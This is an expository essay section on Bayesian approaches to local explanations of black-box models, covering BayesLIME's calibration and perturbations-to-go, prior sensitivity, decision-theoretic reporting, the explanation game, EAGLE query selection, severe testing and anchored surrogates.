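An appendix reports results for different priors on the error variance, using images of the digit 4. The table's rows give the prior guess at the variance, $\sigma_0^2$, and its columns give $n_0$, the number of observations that the guess counts as. Each cell gives the percentage of intervals that contained the reference value.

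| Guess $\sigma_0^2$ | $n_0 = 0.00001$ | $n_0 = 0.1$ | $n_0 = 1$ | $n_0 = 10$ | $n_0 = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 94.2 | 72.2 |
| 0.1 | 95.7 | 96.6 | 96.9 | 98.2 | 99.0 |
| 1 | 96.4 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 96.6 | 98.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The posterior scale of the error variance explains the pattern. It is

$$\frac{n_0\,\sigma_0^2 + N s^2}{n_0 + N},$$

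where $N$ is the number of perturbations and $s^2$ measures the surrogate's error on them. With $N = n_0 = 100$ and a guess close to zero, the estimated variance is half of $s^2$ and the intervals are about 30% too narrow. That alone should reduce coverage to roughly 84%, and the measured figure was lower still.

A guess that is far too high makes the intervals too wide to be informative. In the bottom right-hand cell, by the paper's approximation, the intervals extend at least 2.8 on either side of the estimate, although the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1. Coverage is full there because the intervals include every plausible answer.

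Slack and colleagues warn in the main text that the intervals become uncalibrated with strong priors, but conclude in the appendix that calibration is not very sensitive to the settings. Coverage fell well below 95% in only one of the 25 cells, which supports the appendix's conclusion. But nine cells show 100% coverage, which is also poor calibration.

The grid varies only the prior on the error. The prior on the attributions stays centred at zero with equal variances, so the experiment does not test the effect of a wrong centre, scale or shape. The reference value also comes from the same kind of surrogate with the same kernel. Good coverage therefore means that estimates from 100 perturbations predict the result from 10,000 within their stated uncertainty, but the linear surrogate could still describe the black-box model badly.

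### Testing an explanation against several priors

Standardising the features, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation, keeps the explanation the same when a feature is measured in months instead of years. The explanation still depends on a prior, whose scale is now set by the data used to calculate the standard deviations. If A and B both have a standard deviation of 1, ridge regression attributes 1.6 of the output change to A and 0.4 to B. If the lender's files cover a wider range of applicants and B's standard deviation is 2, it attributes 1.88 to A and 0.12 to B.

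The analyst should also state the prior, including its centre, variances, correlations and shape. For LIME, a complete statement includes the penalty, kernel width and distance measure, since changing the distance measure changed the weight of a typical image from 0.50 to almost zero. These details matter because, as Mukundan and colleagues explain, a prior can select one model even when the observations have not identified it, so anyone who relies on the result must justify the assumptions that excluded the other models.

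A *sensitivity analysis* repeats the explanation under several defensible priors. The table shows the results for the two-feature example, where the output changes by 2 at (2, 1) and by 1 at (0, 1). The kernel weights and noise precision are 1. The prior variances and Laplace width are also 1 unless the table lists another value.

| Prior | One record at (2, 1) | One record at each point | Ten records at each point |
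|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, centre (0, 0) | (0.67, 0.33) | (0.55, 0.64) | (0.52, 0.93) |
| Gaussian, centre (0, 1) | (0.33, 1.17) | (0.36, 1.09) | (0.48, 1.02) |
| Gaussian, centre (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.82, 0.45) | (0.57, 0.89) |
| Gaussian, centre (0, 0), variance of $b$ reduced to ¼ | (0.76, 0.10) | (0.69, 0.27) | (0.62, 0.74) |
| Laplace, reporting the mode | (0.75, 0) | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.95) |

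With one record, A ranks first under four of the priors and B under one, so the analyst should not report a ranking. One record at each point is still too few to report one, although an unpenalised fit would give exactly (0.5, 1). With ten records at each point, B ranks first under all five priors, so the analyst can report that ranking. The size of B's attribution is less certain, ranging from 0.74 to 1.02 across the priors.

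The value of this test depends on the list of priors. Five priors centred near (1, 0) would also have agreed about the single record, but their agreement would have been worthless. If the list included every possible prior, no ranking of A and B would survive, because every exact fit is the posterior mean under some prior. For the same reason, someone with a stake in the result could pick a prior that yields a flattering explanation. The analyst therefore needs to choose the list before seeing the results and have a reason for each entry.

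Some advice may still hold when the ranking changes with the prior. Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether a proposed action is justified throughout the range of values consistent with the evidence. In the two-feature example, an applicant needs to raise the output by 1. Raising A alone by 1 works under (1, 0) but not under (0.5, 1), and raising B alone by 0.5 works only under (0, 2). Raising A by 1 and B by 0.5 changes the output by $a + 0.5b$, which is half of $2a + b$, so it equals 1 for every surrogate on the line. The applicant may have to do more than necessary, but the advice does not depend on the prior as long as the model is close to linear between the two instances.

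## Whether simplicity and usefulness belong in the prior or the loss

An analyst who reports (1, 0) in the two-feature example, attributing everything to A, could argue that black-box models usually depend on few features, so a one-feature explanation is more likely to be true. This is a claim about the model and belongs in the prior. The analyst could also argue that an applicant can use a one-feature explanation more easily. This is a claim about the applicant, which Bayesian decision theory puts in the loss function.

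### From beliefs to a report

Bayesian decision theory separates what a person believes from what that person wants. Watson and Floridi, in *The Explanation Game*, illustrate this with a man deciding whether to carry an umbrella. He assigns a *utility* of 1 to having it in the rain, −1 to carrying it for nothing, −2 to getting wet, and 0 to walking dry without it. If the chance of rain is 50%, carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0 and leaving it has −1, so he should take it. If a forecast lowers the chance to 10%, his preferences stay the same, but the expected utility of carrying it becomes −0.8 and that of leaving it −0.2, so he should leave it at home.

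An analyst can choose an explanation in the same way. Let $L(r, \beta)$ be the loss from reporting the attributions $r$ when the true ones are $\beta$. The best report is the one with the lowest expected loss under the posterior:

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\left[L(r, \beta) \mid \text{data}\right].$$

A loss is a utility with its sign reversed.

With a Laplace prior of width 1 and the exact equation $2a + b = 2$, the posterior mode, median and mean are three different reports. The table shows how each does under three losses:

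| Report $(a, b)$ | Chance that the true $a$ is within 0.01 | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode, (1, 0) | 1.8% | 1.49 | 2.14 |
| Median, (0.76, 0.47) | 1.5% | 1.35 | 1.73 |
| Mean, (0.71, 0.58) | 1.4% | 1.36 | 1.72 |

The total error is the sum of the errors in the two attributions. An analyst whose loss function rewards only near-exact answers should report (1, 0), which leaves B out, while one whose loss grows with the size of the error should report an explanation that divides the attribution between A and B. The two analysts can therefore report different explanations even if they agree completely about the model.

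### A cost for each extra feature

Few applicants want a near-exact match on two decimal places, so that loss is a poor reason for leaving B out. Hahn and Carvalho (2014) suggest a better reason in *Decoupling shrinkage and selection in Bayesian linear models*. They point out that the posterior mean under a Laplace prior almost never contains a zero. They argue that an analyst who wants a short list only to communicate the main trends can shorten the full list after the inference, whatever the prior was.

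Suppose the loss is the squared error in the surrogate's predicted changes at (2, 1) and (0, 1), plus a penalty $c$ for each feature in the report. The best report with both features is the posterior mean, with an expected error of 1.38. The best report with A alone is (1, 0), with an expected error of 1.71. Leaving B out therefore lowers the expected loss when $c$ is more than about 0.34. Under a Gaussian prior with variances of 1, the threshold is 0.16. When $c$ is 0.5, both priors lead to (1, 0), although neither posterior implies that B has no effect.

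The analyst still has to set $c$. *A Bayesian decision-theoretic approach to sparse estimation* (2025) does so by measuring how much predictive power a shorter report loses relative to the posterior mean. Dropping B in the example raises the expected error by about 25% on that measure, and the analyst can print this figure next to the explanation.

### The argument against a prior for simplicity

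Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, argue that a preference for simple explanations belongs in the utility function. In their view, a prior should express assumptions about how the data arise, whereas interpretability is a user's preference, and putting it in the prior mixes that preference with beliefs. They add that using the prior this way gives no reason to expect a good balance between accuracy and simplicity, and that a prior for interpretability is hard to write down for some models, such as neural networks.

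Suppose that, in the two-feature example, an analyst lets a preference for short explanations leak into the prior by cutting the prior variance of $b$ from 1 to 0.01. The posterior mean is then about (1, 0), as desired, but the 95% credible interval for $b$ shrinks from between −1.35 and 2.15 to between −0.19 and 0.20. An applicant who asks what raising B would do is told that it would almost certainly do very little. That answer comes from the analyst's preference for brevity, not from evidence about the black-box model. An analyst who puts the same preference in the loss reports the same attributions but keeps the wide interval.

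Afrabandpey and colleagues' alternative has two steps. They first fit an accurate *reference model* without regard to simplicity. They then look for the simple model, with parameters $\eta$, that minimises

$$\int \pi_x(z)\; \mathrm{KL}\bigl[\,p(y \mid z, \theta)\;\|\;p(y \mid z, \eta)\,\bigr]\,dz + \Omega(\eta).$$

Here $\pi_x$ is the neighbourhood of the explained instance, $\theta$ denotes the reference model's parameters, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one predicted distribution is from another. The penalty $\Omega$ is the loss assigned to complexity. If both models predict normal distributions with the same fixed variance, the divergence is proportional to squared error and the formula is the same as LIME's. The formula alone therefore doesn't settle whether a penalty represents a prior belief or a loss, so the analyst has to say which. The choice affects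 every later use of the posterior.

### What their experiments tested

The main experiments concerned whole models instead of single predictions. On six datasets, including body fat, baseball salaries and wine quality, Afrabandpey and colleagues fitted small decision trees either directly to the training data (the "interpretability prior" version) or to the predictions of a reference model that adds up many small trees (the "interpretability utility" version). Averaged over 50 runs, the utility version was more accurate at every tree size, except for trees with three leaves on one dataset. The differences were not statistically significant for the smallest trees.

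These results are weaker evidence about priors than they seem. Both versions used trees of the same size, so they had the same preference for simplicity. They differed in their targets, since one tree was fitted to noisy outcomes and the other to a model that had already smoothed the noise away. Anyone explaining a fixed black-box model fits its noiseless outputs in either case, so the gain may not carry over.

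They also measured how much the trees changed when they resampled the data. On a scale where 0 means identical trees, the average dissimilarity fell from 0.71 to 0.62 on the body fat dataset. That was the only significant difference among the six datasets, and dissimilarity rose slightly on the car insurance risk dataset.

A separate experiment explained individual predictions, with 200 samples from the neighbourhood of each instance. The table gives the average squared error at the explained instance:

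| Explanation | Boston house prices | Car insurance risk |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, two features | 4.86 | 0.014 |
| Two-step trees, 2.0 and 2.4 features on average | 2.94 | 0.010 |
| LIME, three features | 2.48 | 0.006 |

The three-feature results, which appear in a footnote, are better than those of the trees on both datasets. A tree can also split several times on one feature, so counting features understates its complexity. LIME already penalizes complexity in its objective, so this experiment compares trees with linear surrogates and does not resolve the dispute about priors. The argument about leaking preferences is convincing without the experiments.

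### When simplicity is evidence

That argument has an exception, which Afrabandpey and colleagues state themselves. If simplicity does describe the process behind the data, it belongs in the prior after all. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, defend the broader view that the qualities people value in explanations are parts of a Bayesian calculation. For an explanation $E$ and observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, they write

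$$\log P(E \mid x) = \underbrace{\sum_i \log P(x_i \mid E)}_{\text{descriptiveness}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}}_{\text{co-explanation}} + \text{prior terms} + \text{constant}.$$

Descriptiveness measures how well the explanation predicts each fact separately, and co-explanation measures how well it predicts the way the facts go together. Simplicity is one of the prior terms. In a cited experiment with invented alien diseases, people weighed how well a diagnosis fitted the symptoms against a fixed penalty for more complex diagnoses, which is consistent with the formula.

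Surrogates that fit every nearby instance exactly tie on the first two terms, so the choice among them depends on the prior terms. Simplicity may not break the tie either. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 2) both use one feature, so counting features does not distinguish them.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo also note that simple explanations are easier to remember, apply and teach. These practical advantages would remain even if the world were complicated, so a preference for simple explanations doesn't show that people think they are more probable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on underdetermination, Quine counted simplicity among the virtues he called pragmatic.

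To treat simplicity as a belief, an analyst needs a prior that gives some probability to B having exactly no effect. Hahn and Carvalho consider such a prior unavoidable when the aim is to find out which variables truly matter. Suppose the candidates are "A only", "B only" and "both", and any attribution that a candidate allows has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. The observed change of 2 at (2, 1) then supports them as follows:

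| Candidate | Probability density of the observed change | Posterior if each candidate starts at 1/3 | Posterior if one-feature and two-feature candidates start at 1/2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.121 | 41.1% | 29.2% |
| B only | 0.054 | 18.3% | 13.0% |
| Both | 0.120 | 40.6% | 57.8% |

The data hardly distinguish "A only" from "both", so one instance provides almost no evidence for the simpler explanation. Which one ranks first therefore depends on the analyst's prior probabilities. The third column treats the three candidates equally, and the fourth treats the two levels of complexity equally. Both choices can seem fair, but "A only" ranks first under one and "both" ranks first under the other.

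Even with this prior, the report depends on the loss. In the third column, "A only" is the best answer if the analyst gets credit only for a completely correct set of features. If the analyst gets credit for each feature separately, the report should include B, because the candidates that contain it have a combined probability of 58.9%. Hahn and Carvalho warn that these two rules often choose substantially different models when features are strongly dependent.

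Better evidence for simplicity would come from outside the single instance. Examples include ContextCite's check that few sentences affected most answers, and a record of similar loan decisions that an analyst has explained with plenty of queries. Laudan and the philosopher Jarrett Leplin made the general point in 1991 that two theories with identical consequences can have unequal support, for instance if only one follows from a broader theory that is itself well supported. An analyst who knows that the lender's models generally ignore B has that kind of support for (1, 0).

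### Inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers think that explanatory quality is itself a guide to truth, a view called *abduction* or *inference to the best explanation*. For example, someone who finds breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton in the kitchen may conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack. A burglar could have left the same crumbs, but a burglary explains them less well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out several versions of the rule. In the textbook version, one infers that whichever candidate best explains the evidence is true.

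Bas van Fraassen objected that the best candidate may be "the best of a bad lot", because nothing guarantees that the truth is among the candidates. An analyst who considers only (1, 0) and (0, 2) will choose wrongly if the correct attributions are (0.5, 1). Adding "neither of these" as a candidate makes the list complete but doesn't help much, because it predicts nothing in particular at (0, 1). Another repair is to accept the best candidate only if it is also good enough, but both candidates here fit the data perfectly, so both would pass a test of fit. A more modest rule is to infer only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals. Even that would be false here, because (1, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from (0.5, 1).

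A posterior over the whole line does better because it includes every linear surrogate that fits, but it still leaves out surrogates with interactions and kinds of model the analyst has not thought of. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly been in that position, accepting the best theory they had while the evidence supported others that no one had yet conceived. Philip Kitcher addressed the worry that every theory may have rivals with the same predictions, and wrote in 1993 that a rival deserves attention only once someone produces it. In local explanation, an analyst can easily produce rivals, since any pair $(a, 2 - 2a)$ is one.

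Peter Lipton proposed that Bayesians use explanatory quality to set their priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the difficulty that a Bayesian who already gives the best explanation a high prior, for no particular reason, would not know whether to raise it, lower it or leave it alone. Jonathan Weisberg suggested instead that explanatory considerations could determine how to divide up the possibilities before treating them equally, though he concedes that the proposal does not yet go very far. Choosing between the last two columns of the table above means choosing how to make that division.

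The psychological evidence is mixed. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, people sometimes greatly overestimated the probability of simpler explanations. In other experiments, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to judge probabilities more accurately. An analyst's intuition that (1, 0) is more plausible than (0.5, 1) is therefore only weak evidence.

### The bank that approves the white or the wealthy

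A short explanation can be accurate and still useless to the person who asked for it. Watson and Floridi imagine a bank that lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, in a place where the law protects race but not wealth. The bank denies a loan to Alice, who is black and poor, and tells her the reason was her finances.

The bank could equally have named her race. If the four combinations of race and wealth are equally common, a rule based only on wealth gets the poor white applicant wrong, and a rule based only on race gets the wealthy black applicant wrong. The two explanations are equally accurate and equally simple, but only one gives Alice a reason to go to court. Watson and Floridi call this *counterfactual eclipse* and object that standard methods such as LIME do nothing to prevent it.

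Their remedy is an "explanation game", in which a helper, Bob, offers explanations and Alice asks how the model would respond to other inputs. They score each explanation on accuracy, simplicity and relevance. Accuracy depends on the error of Bob's surrogate, and simplicity depends on how well Alice can predict that surrogate's answers. Relevance is the expected utility of the best action available to Alice, given what she believes after hearing the explanation.

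For Alice, suing is worth 5 if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, and not suing is worth 0. She starts with a probability of 0.5 for each cause, and either explanation raises the one it names to 0.9. The expected utility of suing is then

$$0.9 \times (-1) + 0.1 \times 5 = -0.4 \qquad \text{after the wealth explanation,}$$

$$0.1 \times (-1) + 0.9 \times 5 = 4.4 \qquad \text{after the race explanation.}$$

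She would not sue after receiving the wealth explanation, so its relevance is 0, compared with 4.4 for the race explanation. Watson and Floridi conclude that the race explanation is better.

### Ranking explanations by the beliefs they produce

The conclusion is right about this bank, but the calculation doesn't establish it. Under the bank's rule, Alice would have received the loan if she had been wealthy, and also if she had been white. Both explanations are true, so they don't belong on a list where exactly one explanation can be correct. "The bank refused you because you are neither white nor wealthy" is accurate for all four groups and barely longer, and Alice could learn from it that she has grounds to challenge the refusal.

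The ranking fails when only one of the explanations can be correct. Suppose the probability that race is the cause is 0.1. Suing is then worth $0.1 \times 5 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.4$, so Alice should not sue. An explanation that names race, as persuasive as before, raises her probability to 0.5 and makes suing look worth 2. If the explanation names wealth, she does not sue and gets 0. The ranking therefore puts the race explanation first, whichever cause is true. If Bob followed it with every client like Alice, he would name race every time, nine in ten of the lawsuits would fail, and the average client would lose 0.4. The same rule would rank a reassuring medical explanation above an alarming one.

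In the full game, accuracy also counts, so a false explanation does worse if the data show that it is false. When there are few nearby instances, though, rival explanations tie on accuracy, and relevance would decide between them.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value information in a way that avoids the problem. They average over everything a method might say, under a single joint distribution of messages $v$ and true states $s$:

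$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[u(a, s) \mid v\right]\right].$$

The value of the information is the amount by which $R_V$ exceeds the best result without it. Suppose a method names the correct cause 90% of the time and the probability of race is again 0.1. The method names race in 18% of cases. Alice sues only in those cases and gains 2 on average when she does, so the method is worth $0.18 \times 2 = 0.36$ to her. A method that always names race is worth nothing, because its output is the same whatever the true cause.

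Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from an input and a prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has both and knows how they relate to the true state. Alice doesn't know the bank's rule, so she can still learn from an explanation. Most people also can't extract everything the data contain, but experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help them. Guo and colleagues cite a review of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

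*Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) keeps the ranking by induced belief and uses it to choose the comparison group for Shapley values. In one example, a 21-year-old black defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The utilities are the same as Alice's. Ordinary Shapley values already favour suing. Watson prefers values computed against a group of young, lower-risk defendants with earlier offences because they make racial bias look more probable. The defendant would sue in either case, so the stronger belief doesn't change the decision here. It is an improvement only if it is also more accurate, and the ranking doesn't measure accuracy.

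Watson makes better use of preferences in another example. Two patients, Bert and Ernie, have identical records and the same high predicted risk from diabetes. Bert would rather cut fat and Ernie would rather cut carbohydrates. With a comparison group suited to Bert, body mass index has an attribution of 95 and blood pressure 29, compared with 43 and 67 for a group suited to Ernie. Each comparison group corresponds to a different question about the same model, so it is reasonable to choose between them based on the patients' tastes, though those tastes have no bearing on whether either diet would work.

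### The charge of relativism

Watson and Floridi hold that one explanation can be objectively better than another even if the best explanation depends on who is asking. Once Alice has specified her options, utilities, starting beliefs and preferred level of detail, they argue, the explanations' scores and ranking follow by calculation. They add that a single explanation independent of any audience, even if it existed, would often be useless, like a full printout of a neural network's formula. Watson describes his position as pragmatism, between the view that one explanation is ideal for everyone and the view that all are equally good.

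The reply rebuts the charge that anything goes, but not the objection about rival explanations, because a definite rule can still reward a false belief. Alice's interests can determine which questions an explanation should answer and in how much detail, but they are not evidence about the bank's rule.

The applicant in the two-feature example can respect that division. The output has to rise by 1, approval is worth 10, and raising A costs 1 per unit while raising B costs 4. The table uses the posterior from the Laplace prior and assumes that the model is close to linear:

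| Action | Chance of approval | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Raise A by 1 | 31% | 2.1 |
| Raise A by 2 | 67% | 4.7 |
| Raise A by 1 and B by 0.5 | 100% | 7.0 |

Someone who took the report (1, 0) literally would raise A by 1 and expect a utility of 9. The Gaussian prior changes the first two chances to 33% and 75% but keeps the three actions in the same order. An analyst who reports (1, 0) because it is short should therefore calculate the advice from the full posterior.

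## What further instances can and cannot settle

In the example above, raising A by 1 had a 31% chance of winning approval. That figure reflects the analyst's uncertainty about the black-box model, not randomness in the model. If the model is close to linear, one query at (0, 1) would reveal $b$, the equation $2a + b = 2$ would then give $a$, and the 31% would become either 0% or 100%. A few more queries can settle many disagreements between explanations in this way, but others persist however many instances the analyst collects.

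### How many more queries

BayesLIME's credible intervals help an analyst decide when to stop. Slack and colleagues used them to derive a formula for the number of further queries needed, which they call *perturbations-to-go*. LIME switches each feature on or off with equal probability, so each switch has a variance of 1/4. After $N$ queries with an average kernel weight of $\bar\pi$, the posterior variance of an attribution is roughly

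$$\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi N},$$

where $s^2$ is the surrogate's weighted mean squared error. The analyst makes $S$ seed queries to estimate $s^2$ and $\bar\pi$, chooses a margin $W$, and solves for the number of extra queries $G$ at which 1.96 standard deviations (for 95% confidence) equal $W$:

$$G = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} - S.$$

With 200 seed queries, an error of 0.2, an average weight of 0.5 and a margin of 0.1, this gives

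$$G = \frac{4 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times (0.1/1.96)^2} - 200 \approx 615 - 200 = 415.$$

An error of 0.2 is large for outputs between 0 and 1. If the error were 0.02, about 61 queries in total would be enough, and the analyst could stop after the seeds.

The paper describes $W$ as the width of the whole interval, but in the formula it is the distance from the centre to either end. An analyst who enters 0.1 gets an interval 0.2 wide. A full width of 0.1 requires entering 0.05, which quadruples the total number of queries and raises $G$ from 415 to about 2,259.

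Slack and colleagues tested the formula on 100 images of the digit 4, with 200 seed queries for each. At the loosest margin, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 further queries, and at tighter margins they reached 20,000. After the researchers ran the estimated number of queries, the intervals were close to the requested size. Using the same number of queries for every image would waste queries on some explanations and leave others too uncertain.

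Like BayesLIME's convergence proof, the derivation assumes the analyst switches features independently, so the formula does not apply to real records that all lie along (2, 1). It also assumes the seed queries give a fair estimate of the error. A surrogate with 61 unknowns can fit 50 queries almost perfectly, which makes the error look tiny and further queries look unnecessary.

Slack and colleagues treat overlapping intervals as a sign that the ranking is unclear, but intervals can overlap even when the data support one ranking. If two attributions are 0.15 apart and each has an independent margin of 0.1, their intervals overlap, but the margin on the difference is only $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$, which is smaller than the difference itself. Calculating the interval for the difference directly from the posterior is better, and also accounts for any correlation between the attributions.

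A surrogate can have a narrow interval and still fit poorly. Even with unlimited queries, the best line for $x^3$ between −1 and 1 would have a mean squared error of 0.023.

BayesLIME reports a separate score for this mismatch, the posterior probability density of zero error. In a study with 31 people, Slack and colleagues used this score to pick BayesLIME's best explanation of each handwritten digit and fidelity to pick LIME's. They then masked the parts of the image that each explanation ranked highest. People misread 30.7% of the digits with BayesLIME's masks and 25.7% with LIME's, a small advantage for BayesLIME. But the study measured which parts people need to recognise a digit, and the network may rely on different parts.

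### Choosing which queries to make

Random queries often return information the analyst already has. BayesLIME's alternative, *focused sampling*, first fits the surrogate to a small random set. It then generates a batch of candidate inputs and calculates the uncertainty of the surrogate's prediction for each. It draws some of the candidates at random, favouring the uncertain ones, queries the black-box model on them, refits the surrogate and repeats. For a candidate $z$, the uncertainty depends on $z^{\top}Vz$, where $V = (X^{\top}WX + I)^{-1}$ is the posterior covariance divided by the error variance.

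Slack and colleagues tested focused and random sampling on 100 photographs of French bulldogs, using explanations from 10,000 random queries as the reference. Focused sampling came within a set distance of the reference explanations after about 300 queries. Random sampling needed more than 450, so focused sampling used about a third fewer.

In March 2026, Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, proposed a different rule, EAGLE. It multiplies the uncertainty by the candidate's kernel weight $\pi(z)$ and picks the candidates with the highest scores:

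$$\pi(z)\,z^{\top}Vz.$$

Querying $z$ multiplies the determinant of $V^{-1}$ by one plus its score. This determinant measures how tightly the data constrain all the attributions together, so the candidate with the highest score gives the largest expected reduction in uncertainty, in the information-theoretic sense.

The two-feature example shows what the kernel weight adds. Suppose the analyst has the single instance at (2, 1) and a kernel of $e^{-D^2/10}$, where $D$ is the distance from the explained instance:

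| Candidate | Uncertainty $z^{\top}Vz$ | Kernel weight | EAGLE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 4.96 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| (0, 1) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| (1, −2) | 5.00 | 0.61 | 3.03 |

A query at (4, 2) can't help divide the effect between A and B, but focused sampling scores it almost as highly as (1, −2), which can. This is because predictions far from the explained instance are uncertain even in directions the analyst has already tested. EAGLE gives the distant candidate less weight, so it ranks (1, −2) clearly higher.

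Chugh and colleagues compared EAGLE with BayesLIME on four tabular and two image datasets, explaining 50 instances from each. Every run began with 10 seed queries and added batches of 10, chosen from 1,000 candidates, up to 500 queries. EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to constrain the attributions as tightly as BayesLIME did with 500, and 60 to 240 to match BayesLIME's consistency between runs at 500.

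The first saving is almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured tightness by the same determinant that EAGLE maximises at each step. That determinant depends only on which inputs the analyst queries, not on what the model returns. The second saving is more independent evidence, but only of consistency.

They also compared the top five features from repeated runs, dividing the number of features that two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists that share four features score 0.67. Across the six datasets, EAGLE's average score ranged from 0.78 to 0.86, and LIME's from 0.65 to 0.77. EAGLE scored highest on four of them, but a method with decision-tree surrogates beat it on COMPAS and GLIME beat it on ImageNet.

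Selecting queries takes time as well. On COMPAS, where the black-box model was a fast random forest, LIME took 0.11 seconds to produce an explanation with 500 queries, EAGLE took 8.2 seconds and BayesLIME took 14.6 seconds. LIME could have made tens of thousands of random queries in the time EAGLE took. Careful selection is worthwhile when queries are slow, expensive or limited in number.

Querying more instances also has diminishing returns. Chugh and colleagues prove that the scores of the first $t$ queries with $d$ features add up to at most $2d\log(1 + t/d)$. With 20 features, this limit is about 130 after 500 queries and only 157 after 1,000. They also show that the number of queries needed grows in proportion to $d$, and that halving the permitted error takes about four times as many queries. This result assumes that the queries keep adding information in every direction. If the records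 have perfectly correlated features, no selection rule can satisfy that assumption.

### Severe tests

All of these methods begin with a prior. Watson argues for a different standard and complains that most explanation methods disregard error rates and *severe testing*, an idea that the philosopher Deborah Mayo developed. A claim passes a severe test only if it would probably have failed had it been false.

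By this standard, a query at (0, 1) tests the claim that only A matters, since (1, 0) predicts no change there and (0, 2) predicts a change of 2. Another record along (2, 1) would not help test the claim, because (0, 2) would fit it as well as (1, 0) does. Suppose the surrogate's errors at (0, 1) are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the analyst rejects (1, 0) if the output changes by more than 1. The analyst will reject (1, 0) about 2.3% of the time if it is correct, and keep it about 2.3% of the time if (0, 2) is correct. Neither rate depends on what the analyst believed beforehand.

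Those rates still depend on a guess about the surrogate's errors, which a test based on random sampling can avoid. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the rule "this lender approves homeowners" holds for at least 95% of homeowners in the neighbourhood. If the true share is lower, the chance that $n$ randomly drawn homeowners all get approval is below $0.95^n$. With 59 draws this bound is less than 5%, so the test is demanding, and it requires no prior and no assumption about the shape of the model. With four draws the bound is 81%, so a pass means very little.

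The error rate also has to cover every claim the analyst tried. If 20 rules each hold for slightly less than 95% of cases, there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes the 59-draw test. Keeping the overall risk below 5% takes 117 draws per rule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis without this kind of correction found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

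The paper recommends also running an explanation method on a network with random weights, to see whether it produces an equally convincing explanation. An analyst who has only inputs and outputs can instead shuffle the outputs among the instances and check whether the surrogate fits the real pairing better than the shuffled ones. Four instances have only 24 orderings, so the real one would fit best by chance about 4% of the time. If the surrogate has as many unknowns as instances, it can usually fit every ordering perfectly, in which case the test can't detect anything.

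Severe testing can replace the prior when the analyst can draw enough instances that distinguish between the competing explanations. It does not help when no available instance can distinguish between them, and someone who has to act on only four records still needs another reason to prefer one explanation.

### Four kinds of failure

Whether more instances will help depends on what has gone wrong. To estimation error, misspecification and non-identifiability, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds a fourth kind of failure, a mismatch between what the analyst measured and what the analyst claims. Cases from the earlier sections illustrate each:

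| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | LIME's contradictory attributions on COMPAS with 100 and 2,000 perturbations | More queries, or better-chosen ones |
| Misspecification | A straight line fitted to $x^3$, or a list of superpixels offered as the reason for a "retro" label on sepia photographs | A different kind of surrogate, or a smaller neighbourhood |
| Non-identifiability | Income and debt perfectly correlated in every record | An instance that separates them, or an assumption that the analyst can defend |
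| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Agreement between repeated runs, offered as evidence that an explanation is accurate | A measurement of accuracy |

A temporary tie belongs in the first row. An example is having 50 queries for 61 unknowns when the analyst can make more random queries. Only a permanent tie counts as non-identifiability.

### When 100,000 samples do worse than 100

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) show that extra data can do little to correct a mismatch. They require a surrogate to be *anchored*, meaning it must match the black-box output exactly on the explained instance. If a model sets a borrower's interest rate at 8%, an anchored explanation might attribute −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8. KernelSHAP also has this property, but it gives every feature an attribution. Koriche and colleagues limit the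 number of non-zero coefficients, to five in most of their experiments.

Explanations are judged by two measures. *Fidelity error* is the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the black-box model's outputs across the neighbourhood. *Relevance error* measures how far the model's outputs differ from its output on the explained instance, using only inputs that have the same surrogate weighted sum as that instance. For a yes-or-no decision, this is the share of those inputs that get the opposite decision from the model.

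Koriche and colleagues explained ten neural network predictions on each of 16 datasets, using 5,000 samples per explanation. LIME often had the lower fidelity error, but its relevance error was higher than that of the best anchored surrogates on 15 datasets and equal on the other. It was typically about 1.3 times as large. On Nomao, a dataset with 149 yes-or-no features, the relevance error was 0.405 for LIME and 0.225 for the best anchored surrogate. Results varied widely between the ten predictions on each dataset, so the consistent direction across datasets is stronger evidence than the gap on any one dataset.

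A further experiment varied the sample size on four of the datasets. The anchored methods improved until they had between 1,000 and 5,000 samples and then levelled off. LIME's relevance error hardly changed. On all four datasets, the anchored explanations with 100 samples had a lower relevance error than LIME with 100,000.

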